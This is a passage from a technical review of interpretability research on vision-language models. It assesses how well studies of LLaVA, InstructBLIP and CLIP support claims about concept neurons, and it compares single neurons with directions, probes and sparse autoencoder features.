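| a dog with a cat | a lion and a zebra | a tiger | a dog with a cat |
| a man surfing on a wave | a man in a kayak on a lake | a girl in the water | a man surfing on a wave |
| a man and his horse | the soldiers on the road | the soldiers | a man and his horse |
| a cake with a message written on it | no change | the day | no change |

The selected neurons clearly affect these captions, but it's less clear that their effect is specific to one concept. For the surfing picture, the researchers chose neurons for their effect on "man", but after they ablated 100 of them, the caption still mentioned the man and no longer mentioned surfing. A concept neuron should affect its own concept more than others, and the researchers didn't compare these effects across the test images.

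The ablation also tests large groups of neurons, chosen separately for each picture. No experiment ablates the horse neuron alone to test whether the model stops mentioning horses. Even ablating 50 neurons, the smallest group in the experiment, often changed the caption little or not at all.

### Scoring neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) studied LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two models trained to follow instructions about pictures, in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*. They claim that the neurons they identified are sensitive, specific and causally effective, but they measure sensitivity and specificity quite differently from how this report does.

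Their score for a neuron and a noun is

score = activation × output weight for the noun

where the activation is at the last position before the model produces the noun, and the output weight comes from vocabulary projection. This is the neuron's direct effect on the noun's logit. It ignores any effect through later layers, which the gradient in Schwettmann and colleagues' score includes. That may be why the two methods find neurons in different places. Most of the top neurons in GPT-J were in layers 5 to 10 of 28, while Pan and colleagues found theirs mainly in the higher layers. LLaVA's top three for "church" were in layers 31, 34 and 39.

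This score doesn't require the neuron to respond to the picture. A neuron that fires whenever the model is about to write "church" would score highly even if the prompt contained only text. Pan and colleagues therefore also looked at activations over the image patches in LLaVA, and their examples show high activations on the regions that depict the concept. They couldn't do this for InstructBLIP because it condenses each picture into 32 vectors.

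The "semantic sensitivity" measure compares the noun with the neuron's top ten output words, so it isn't sensitivity in the sense of a hit rate. A high result is close to guaranteed, because a neuron can score highly for "church" only if its output weights favour "church".

Two other tests concern how consistently the same neurons appear. In the first, Pan and colleagues shuffled the patch vectors before they entered the language model and found that most top neurons stayed the same. But they counted only nouns that were in the captions both before and after shuffling. If the model still writes "church", we would expect the neurons promoting "church" to still be active. Also, the image encoder had processed the intact picture before the shuffling, so shuffling the vectors isn't the same as moving the church to another part of the photograph.

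The second test is closer to measuring sensitivity. They took five pictures containing the same noun, found the top 100 neurons for each, and counted how many were common to all five. The overlap was above 20% in LLaVA and mostly above 40% in InstructBLIP, far more than chance would give. With Schwettmann and colleagues' method, it was mainly below 10% in LLaVA and below 30% in InstructBLIP.

An overlap doesn't give any neuron's hit rate. If 20 neurons are in the top 100 for all five church pictures, those 20 may be in the top 100 for every church. But the overlap could also come from about 150 neurons that are each in the top 100 for two-thirds of churches, since 150 × (2/3)⁵ is about 20.

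### A specificity score that doesn't depend on the picture

To test specificity, Pan and colleagues compared each neuron's scores for related and random words. With ten words of each kind, the average score in LLaVA was 2.333 for related words and 0.014 for random ones. In InstructBLIP, the averages were 1.774 and 0.008.

The related words were the ones with the neuron's highest output weights, so the neuron was bound to score higher for them. The activation also multiplies both scores, so it cancels out of their ratio. If the average output weight is 0.5 for related words and 0.003 for random ones, an activation of 4 gives scores of 2 and 0.012, and an activation of 1 gives 0.5 and 0.003. The ratio is about 167 in both cases. It would be the same whether the neuron fired equally on every picture or only for churches.

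This measures how narrow the neuron's output is, which is useful to know, but specificity concerns the range of inputs it responds to, and testing that requires pictures without the concept. Pan and colleagues also compared neurons across the different nouns in example pictures, but all of those pictures contained the concepts in question.

### Changing a bird into a cat

In one of two tests of causal effect, Pan and colleagues added random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for a noun. For an example picture of a tree, adding noise to the neurons for "leaves" or "sky" removed that word from the output and left the text mostly fluent, while adding it to the neurons for "tree" or "branches" produced gibberish. Adding the same noise to five random neurons changed nothing.

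The random neurons are a weak control because many of them probably have activations near zero, and noise in the output weights of such neurons has almost no effect. Noise in any five equally active neurons might do as much damage.

In the second, more careful experiment, Pan and colleagues adjusted the neurons' output weights instead of adding noise. They aimed to make a different noun more likely and used a penalty to keep the change small. LLaVA's caption "a white cat sleeping in a tree" became "a white monkey sleeping in a tree". When the new noun was "iPhone", the caption described a white iPhone on a tree stump.

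They also tested an edited model on other pictures. After they changed "bird" to "cat" using a photograph of a bird on a beach, the model described a pigeon in a puddle as a cat sitting in a puddle. Its caption for a picture of a waterfall didn't change.

This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the edit carried over to a picture the researchers had not used to choose the neurons. It suggests that some of the same neurons were active for both birds. But the researchers tested only one picture with a bird and one without, and the one without showed a waterfall, which is an easier test of specificity than a squirrel or an aeroplane. The edit also gives the neurons new output weights, so it shows that researchers can use them to control the word, but not that the original model needed them to say "bird".

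### Missing hit rates and false-alarm rates

| | Schwettmann and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Average activation by category on new images, but no hit rate | Overlap of top neurons across five pictures, but no hit rate |
| Specificity | The same averages for nine other categories, but no false-alarm rate | Assumed from output words, apart from an editing example |
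| Causal effect | Measured for groups of 50 to 6,400 neurons on the pictures used to choose them | Shown in examples for small groups, including one new picture of the concept |

Both studies start from a noun in the model's own caption, which hides cases where a neuron fails to respond to its concept. Suppose the horse neuron does not activate for a picture of a horse, and the model's caption is "a man on a beach". The researchers would then look for "man" neurons and never record the horse neuron's failure. A fair measure of sensitivity has to test the neuron on all the pictures that contain horses, whether or not the model's captions mention them.

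The claim that unit 2019 "detects horses" so far rests mostly on its top-activating images and output words. COCO's annotators have already marked the objects in each photograph, so a researcher could test the claim by fixing a threshold for the unit, running the model on the whole validation set and counting hits and false alarms. They could then ablate that unit alone and compare captions for horse pictures with captions for other pictures.

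### Choosing neurons and testing them on the same pictures

A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so some will score highly on any picture by luck. Suppose that none of 350,000 neurons has anything to do with horses, and that their scores on a horse picture are drawn at random from a normal distribution centered on zero. The top 100 will all score more than 3.4 standard deviations above zero, but the same 100 will average about zero on a new horse picture.

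Real scores aren't pure noise, but the problem remains whenever researchers choose and test neurons on the same pictures. Schwettmann and colleagues' ablation has this limitation. Their score estimates how much ablating a neuron affects one noun in one picture, and they then ablate the top-scoring neurons and measure the effect on that noun in that picture. The result confirms that the estimate works, but it doesn't show that the same neurons would matter for that noun in other pictures.

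Researchers should choose neurons on one set of pictures and test them on another, as Schwettmann and colleagues did when they measured average activations. Comparing the chosen neurons with random ones in an ablation can't replace this step, because if the same pictures are used for both, only the chosen neurons were selected for high scores on them.

### Neurons ranked by their effect on a task

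Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024) later proposed another way to score neurons, for models that handle several kinds of input, in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. In *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attributed outputs to several neurons jointly and improved answers to questions about pictures by adjusting activations.

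Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, have much better controls than the 2023 studies. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B four tasks on the same 12,000 COCO photographs: answering questions, reading text, writing captions and matching pictures to captions. They used 7,000 photographs to choose neurons and a different 3,000 to test them. Their method, HONES, has four steps:

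1. Replace each attention head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, and find the 25 or 30 heads whose replacement most damages the task.
2. Calculate each neuron's direct contribution to the right answer from its activation and output weights.
3. Disrupt each important head and record how far the neuron's contribution falls.
4. Rank all neurons by their average fall, with more weight on the more important heads, and take the top 1%.

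The table shows how far performance fell, as a percentage of the original score, when the researchers masked 1% of the neurons (about 3,500 in LLaVA).

| Neurons masked in LLaVA | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% by HONES | 27.3% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 7.4% |
| Top 1% by average activation | 6.8% | 15.5% | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| Random 1% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

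The middle row is a useful control, because it shows that high activation alone doesn't explain most of the damage. (Its figure for reading text may be unreliable. Three of the comparison methods have exactly the same text-reading results for LLaVA and Qwen, which looks like a copying error.)

Wang and colleagues then split LLaVA's top neurons by how many tasks they ranked highly for. The last column subtracts the average fall on the other three tasks from the fall on the group's own task. A negative fall means performance improved.

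| Neurons masked | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Matching | Specific effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions only | 5.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 4.5 |
| Reading text only | −0.5% | 6.5% | −0.4% | −0.6% | 7.0 |
| Captions only | 0.5% | −2.0% | 6.2% | −0.2% | 6.8 |
| Matching only | 0.3% | −2.3% | −2.7% | 2.7% | 4.3 |
| All four tasks | 1.4% | 0.2% | 3.9% | 1.2% | |

Masking each single-task group damages that group's own task most, so the effects are fairly specific. Masking some shared groups does more damage. Masking the neurons shared by questions and matching lowered question answering by 10.7%, while masking equally many random neurons lowered it by 0.2%. Wang and colleagues see the neurons for answering questions as a hub that supports the other tasks. But the groups may differ in size, so a bigger fall doesn't mean that each neuron matters more. Masking the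 neurons shared by questions and text reading lowered text reading by 9.8% but question answering by only 1.3%, even though these neurons were in the top 1% for both.

The results also depend on whether the photographs contain text. Captioning suffered most when the researchers masked neurons shared by question answering, captioning and text reading. After they removed the text from the photographs, masking the neurons shared by only question answering and captioning did the most damage.

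This is good evidence of a causal effect on new pictures, but the effect is on tasks rather than concepts. A neuron that LLaVA needs for reading text may respond to letters, to the instruction or to something else. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often these neurons fire when a particular concept is present and when it is absent. The same design would work for concepts if a researcher replaced the four tasks with questions about things such as horses, boats, chairs and bread.

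### Five neurons that LLaVA can't do without

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for the smallest number of neurons whose removal would make a model fail completely. For each of ten kinds of object, they ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 300 pictures, ranked its neurons by average activation size, and masked them one by one while testing the model on 100 other pictures of the same kind.

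Masking five neurons was enough to make the model collapse. For dogs, its perplexity rose from 2.2 to about 8,800, and its output was empty or repetitive. The same five neurons, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30 of 32, caused the collapse for all ten objects. Masking five random neurons had a negligible effect. InstructBLIP collapsed only after Lu and colleagues masked between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object.

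By contrast, the researchers had to mask 17% to 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's image encoder before its descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and the model still wrote fluently.

Ablating five neurons chosen for their high activations on dog pictures removes every description of a dog on new pictures, while ablating random neurons has no effect. But the same five neurons are just as necessary for describing sofas, trains and apples, so their specific effect on dogs is close to zero. A researcher who tested only dogs would have missed this and could easily have called them dog neurons. The collapse, once it happens, also affects prompts with no picture.

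These neurons may be extreme cases of the constant neuron described earlier, because Lu and colleagues chose them for consistently large activations. Replacing each of the five activations with its average would test this.

Wang and colleagues' results for the same model are hard to reconcile with this collapse. Their top 1% of neurons by average activation should include most of the five, yet masking that 1% lowered question answering by only 6.8%. The two studies record activations at different points in the MLP, which could produce different rankings. They may also have masked different positions. Wang and colleagues define a neuron by its activation at the last position of the prompt, and if they masked it only there, its activations at the image patches and earlier words would have remained. A neuron in these models has hundreds of activations for a single picture, so its measured effect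 depends on how many of them the researcher changes.

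## Single neurons compared with groups, directions and sparse autoencoder features

A model may recognise horses reliably even if none of its neurons passes the three tests for "horse". That failure is evidence against the single neuron as the unit of representation, but the model could still represent horses with a pattern over many neurons. To find out whether it does, researchers have to apply the tests to other units. Oikarinen and colleagues treat anything that gives one number per input as a unit, so their scores apply equally to neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder features.

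### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and a researcher runs 1,000 pictures through it:

| Picture shows | Pictures | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Car | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| Bread | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Horse and car | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| None of these | 690 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 has the same activation for horses and bread, so no threshold can separate them. Directions that combine the two neurons do much better. Here the threshold is 4.5 for the sum and 1.5 for everything else:

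| Unit | Concept | Precision | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 | horse | 52% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 | bread | 48% | 100% |
| Neuron 2 | car | 52% | 100% |
| Neuron 2 | bread | 48% | 100% |
| Neuron 1 − neuron 2 | horse | 100% | 91% |
| Neuron 2 − neuron 1 | car | 100% | 91% |
| Neuron 1 + neuron 2 | bread | 91% | 100% |

The directions fail only on the ten pictures with both a horse and a car, which produce the same activations in this layer as pictures of bread. With 100 such pictures instead of ten, the horse and car directions would each have 50% sensitivity, and the bread direction would have 50% precision. Storing three concepts in two neurons works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

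Ablation gives confusing results too. If later layers read the three directions, zeroing neuron 1 removes the horse signal from horse pictures. But it also changes the activations for bread from (3, 3) to (0, 3), which later layers would read as a car.

This is a small version of what researchers call superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, defines the superposition hypothesis as the claim that a model's activations encode more features than they have dimensions. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If a model uses those extra directions, each neuron contributes to several concepts, which would explain why some neurons are polysemantic.

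Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every concept. The success of sparse autoencoders does not prove it either, because they can find interpretable features in activations without superposition.

### Scoring a neuron's top images for mixed content

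Goh and colleagues judged by eye which CLIP neurons were polysemantic. Newer methods score a neuron from its top-activating examples, usually by checking whether those examples fall into separate groups.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, crop each top image to the part that matters for the neuron and convert the crops into vectors with a model such as CLIP. They then calculate two scores:

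- Clarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of crops.
- Polysemanticity is 1 minus the cosine similarity between two groups of crops. A clustering program makes the groups, and the sum of the vectors in each group represents it.

The program always makes two groups, even for a neuron with one clear concept. Polysemanticity is 0.1 if the groups are brown dogs and white dogs, with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.7 if they are dogs and cars, with a similarity of 0.3.

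These scores correlated with human judgements at above 0.74 in studies with more than 218 participants. The researchers found that neurons in vision transformers tended to be less clear than those in ResNets, and a small ResNet had more polysemantic neurons than larger ResNets. Penalising activity during training made neurons clearer and less polysemantic. Dropout made the neurons of one convolutional network clearer but more redundant. Zhou and colleagues had found that dropout left fewer units matching a concept in Network Dissection, so the effect of dropout may depend on the network or the measure.

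Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, also try to rule out groups that arise by chance. They take the 50 image patches that most activate a ResNet-50 channel, convert them into CLIP vectors and divide them into two to five clusters. Their index multiplies three scores:

- how well separated the clusters are;
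- how closely the clusters match the images' class labels;
- how much better each cluster fits its best text description than its second-best.

They compare each score with randomised data and rescale it so that 0.5 means chance and 1 means far above chance. A neuron at chance on all three scores has an index of 0.5³, or 0.125. The index distinguished real channels in the network's last stage from the random baseline with an AUC of 0.987, and it was generally higher in the last stage than in the one before.

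The calibration has serious problems. For the first score, the random baseline is the same set of vectors, randomly rotated. Rotation leaves every distance between vectors unchanged, so the clusters should be just as well separated as before. This is hard to reconcile with the reported AUC of 1.000 for that score alone. The third score measures whether each cluster has a clear description, but not whether the descriptions differ. Two clusters of dogs could both clearly fit "dog" and score well.

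The results also depend heavily on the settings. Ranking the neurons with 40 patches instead of 50 gave a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original ranking. Switching to a different text encoder gave a correlation of 0.21 for the third score. The index may be useful for finding neurons to examine, but it seems too unstable to determine whether a neuron is polysemantic.

Both methods use only the strongest activations, so they can't detect a second concept that activates the neuron moderately.

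### Does the neuron affect both concepts?

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten neurons with a high index by replacing the image patch that activated each neuron most with another patch from the same cluster, a different cluster or an unrelated neuron. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, while the other two kinds lowered it.

They call this causal validation, and it shows that the patch's content affects the neuron. But it changes the neuron's input and measures its activation, so it doesn't test whether the neuron affects the model's output. The result is also odd for a polysemantic neuron. Patches from both clusters were among the 50 that activated it most, so one would expect either kind to keep its activation high. Perhaps the new patch often clashed with the rest of the image.

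Barez and colleagues require more. Under their definition, a neuron is polysemantic only if

1. it has a large activation for each of two distinct concepts, and
2. intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour for both concepts.

Suppose a neuron fires for both dogs and cars, but changing it affects only how the model handles dogs. SemanticLens would probably rate the neuron as polysemantic, but it doesn't meet this definition. The definition excludes responses that the network doesn't use, but it is harder to apply because redundancy and self-repair can hide a neuron's effect.

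The definition also requires only that the concepts be *distinct*, although Barez and colleagues introduce polysemanticity as a response to concepts that seem unrelated. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron fires for spiders and for the superhero. If it also affects CLIP's output for both, it is polysemantic under the formal definition, though many people would say it represents one broad concept. The texts that Gandelsman and colleagues matched to CLIP neurons raise the same question, since only some of them could belong to one topic. The share of neurons that count as polysemantic therefore depends on how finely researchers divide concepts.

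### Removing 40 labelled neurons

If a concept is spread over several neurons, a researcher might try to find and remove them all. Dreyer and colleagues tried this in a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma from other skin conditions. The network relied on irrelevant features such as rulers, plasters and reddish skin. The researchers searched for these features in the images that most activated each neuron, then removed the 40 neurons they identified from the 512 in the layer before the output.

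Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, but the network remained highly sensitive to the irrelevant features. Adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by over 20%. Retraining the network on images with artificial rulers, plasters and tints reduced its sensitivity much more.

The remaining 472 neurons evidently still carried information about redness, so removing the neurons that look most like "red skin" neurons did not remove all of that information from the layer. A neuron that responds mainly to something else, and only weakly to redness, would not have red skin in its top images, so this search would miss it.

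### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions instead of neurons, and researchers don't have to choose the concepts beforehand. It takes a layer's activations *h* and calculates

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*𝒹*z* + *b*𝒹

where *z* holds the features' activations and *ĥ* is the rebuilt version of *h*. The standard type learns its weights by minimising

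‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

Some sparse autoencoders are trained with a loss that has two terms, one penalizing inaccurate reconstruction and the other penalizing feature activity. Others allow only a fixed number of features to be active. There are usually several times as many features as neurons.

For the two-neuron layer, these three features would rebuild every picture's activations perfectly:

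- horse = max(0, *n*₁ − *n*₂)
- car = max(0, *n*₂ − *n*₁)
- bread = max(0, *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 3)

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has separate features for horse, car and bread, where neuron 1 is the sum of horse and bread, and neuron 2 is the sum of car and bread. Copying the two neurons would reconstruct the activations equally well, but would need two active features for bread instead of one. Setting the horse feature to zero removes the horse signal without making bread look like a car, as setting neuron 1 to zero would. But a picture with both a horse and a car still activates the bread feature, because it produces the same activations as bread, so perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a feature matches its label.

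*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a small text-only language model and examined individual features for specificity, sensitivity and influence on the model's predictions. The paper used "specificity" to mean that the concept is usually present when the feature fires, which is precision as defined earlier, and used "sensitivity" in its usual sense. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the paper's automated scores for labels used rank correlation on a mix of top-activating and random examples, and this kind of sampling tends not to detect when a label is too broad.

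### Purer features in CLIP

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares autoencoder features with CLIP's own units. The researchers trained autoencoders on ImageNet activations from five places in a CLIP vision transformer. They scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activated the unit strongly. They measured similarity with DINOv2, a separate vision model. The table shows the range of the highest unit scores across the five places.

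| Units | Highest score |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP's own units | 0.01 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder, same width | 0.57–0.73 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder, same width | 0.82–0.86 |
| Either autoencoder, 64 times as wide | 1.00 |

A BatchTopK autoencoder limits the average number of active features per image. The Matryoshka autoencoder here has the same limit and also learns to rebuild the activations from smaller sets of its features. At the final layer, about 90% of the features in the Matryoshka autoencoder of the same width scored higher than CLIP's own units.

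The researchers also showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set looked more alike. People chose the unit with the higher score in 79% of cases. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were close and 94% when they were furthest apart.

This is good evidence that many of the features have consistent top images. The comparison with CLIP's own units is much less convincing, partly because of how the score treats units that are never silent. It rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. CLIP's own units here can be positive or negative, so an ordinary image may end up near 0.5. Suppose a unit has a rescaled activation of 1 on 100 koala pictures and 0.5 on 49,900 other images. Pairs of koala pictures then have less than 0.002% of the total weight, so the score is close to that of a unit with no concept. A feature that is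 zero on the other images would get its whole score from the koalas. (This assumes that the score divides by the total weight, as a weighted average should. The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, which could not give a score near 1 for a feature that is usually silent.)

The choice of units also favours the autoencoder, because the study compares its features with single coordinates of the residual stream or of the final output, not with MLP neurons. Barez and colleagues explain that a transformer's MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role. Coordinates of the residual stream have no comparable role, so there is less reason to expect one of them to match a concept. The study therefore doesn't show that autoencoder features are purer than the MLP neurons that Gandelsman and colleagues examined.

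A high score doesn't imply high sensitivity either, because a feature that fired on only two nearly identical koala photographs could score close to 1 while missing all other koalas. Features also leave out some of what the layer contains. With about 20 active features per image, the final-layer Matryoshka autoencoder explained 66.8% of the variation in the activations. Allowing only one active feature per image made the features purer but reduced the explained variation to 31.3%.

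### Making LLaVA write about pencils

The same study tested causal effect in LLaVA, whose image encoder is a version of CLIP. The researchers placed an autoencoder after the encoder and set one feature to a chosen value at every image position, leaving the language model unchanged. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem, raising a "pencil" feature made the poem mention attributes of pencils and eventually only pencils. In a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, lowering a "knife" feature removed the knives from the description but left the strawberries.

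In a larger test, they fixed one feature at 100 and asked LLaVA to describe a picture in one word. They then used CLIP to measure how well the answer matched the images that most activated that feature.

| Input picture | Without steering | With steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White image, 1,000 features | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet images, 10 features | 0.211 | 0.263 |

For comparison, ImageNet pictures averaged 0.283 with their correct class names and 0.185 with random ones. Steering therefore closed roughly half the gap between these two averages.

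This shows that many of these features can influence what LLaVA writes, but the evidence comes mostly from raising them. To show that LLaVA needs the pencil feature to recognise pencils, the researchers would have to set it to zero on pictures of pencils. In the knife example they used negative values, which do more than remove a feature that is normally zero or positive. The larger test also used only the first features in the autoencoder. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, these have to rebuild the activations without the rest, so they may be broader and more influential than most.

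The main experiments do not steer LLaVA with single neurons for comparison. Pan and colleagues had already changed LLaVA's captions by editing the output weights of small groups of neurons, so features are not the only way to control the output. Not all features have a recognisable effect, either. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests on GPT-2's MLP layers, labels for autoencoder features matched the text generated when those features were amplified hardly more often than chance.

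### Features that miss instances of their concept

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested hit rates on a large scale, but in text-only models. The researchers collected 15 pieces of text that activated a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new texts on which it fired. This method doesn't require labeling the feature first, so a bad label can't lower the score.

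In one autoencoder with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, most of the 2,061 features tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

The new texts could have been poor examples, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing their source. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The misses therefore seem to be real failures of the features rather than a result of poor examples.

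Average sensitivity was lower in wider autoencoders, at 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in smaller tests of seven types of autoencoder, including Matryoshka ones. The averages probably overstate sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger.

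One cause of misses is absorption, in which a specific feature fires instead of a general one in some cases that the general one should cover. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" does. If words with their own features make up 60% of the S-words in a text, the general feature's sensitivity is only 40%, even if its precision is perfect.

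Tian and colleagues' method could easily miss this problem because it generates texts similar to those on which the feature fired, and "short" would not be among them. The S feature could then fire on nearly all the new texts and seem highly sensitive. Detecting absorption requires a separate list of words that start with S, just as testing a horse neuron requires pictures of horses chosen without looking at the neuron.

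### The case for each unit

The main argument for studying neurons is that they are part of the model. Different researchers can study the same neuron in the same network, and they don't need a second network to find it. Tian and colleagues similarly distinguish neurons, which are part of the model, from features, which are learned approximations of it. In MLP and convolutional layers, the activation function also gives single neurons a special role. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that removing real units from image classifiers damaged particular classes more than removing random directions did.

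Autoencoder features depend on choices unrelated to the original model. Widening an autoencoder can split one feature into several. This may help, as when a "bank" feature divides into features for investment banks and river banks, but it may also replace a useful broad concept with many narrow ones. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random starting point. Rare features tend to be less stable than common, clear ones, so a claim that the model "has" a particular rare feature may depend on one training run.

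The argument for features is that a network need not give each concept its own neuron. If it stores horses as *n*₁ − *n*₂, neuron 1 is easy to identify but isn't necessarily a good horse detector. Features can represent such combinations, and Barez and colleagues conclude that many are much purer than single neurons. The features' instability is a reason to repeat the training and test those that recur, but it doesn't make every feature an artefact.

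For a known concept, Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods may be more reliable, such as a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a layer's activations. If a probe detects horses accurately in new pictures and no single neuron does, a single neuron is the wrong unit for detecting horses. But the model may not use the direction the probe found. Even a direction that does change the output may be only one of several ways the model represents the concept.

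A fair comparison would use the same labelled pictures for MLP neurons, autoencoder features, random directions and a probe. Researchers would choose the best unit of each kind using half the pictures, then measure its hits, false alarms and causal effect on the other half. They would also have to choose from the same number of candidates for each method, because a chance match is far more likely among a million features than among a few thousand neurons.
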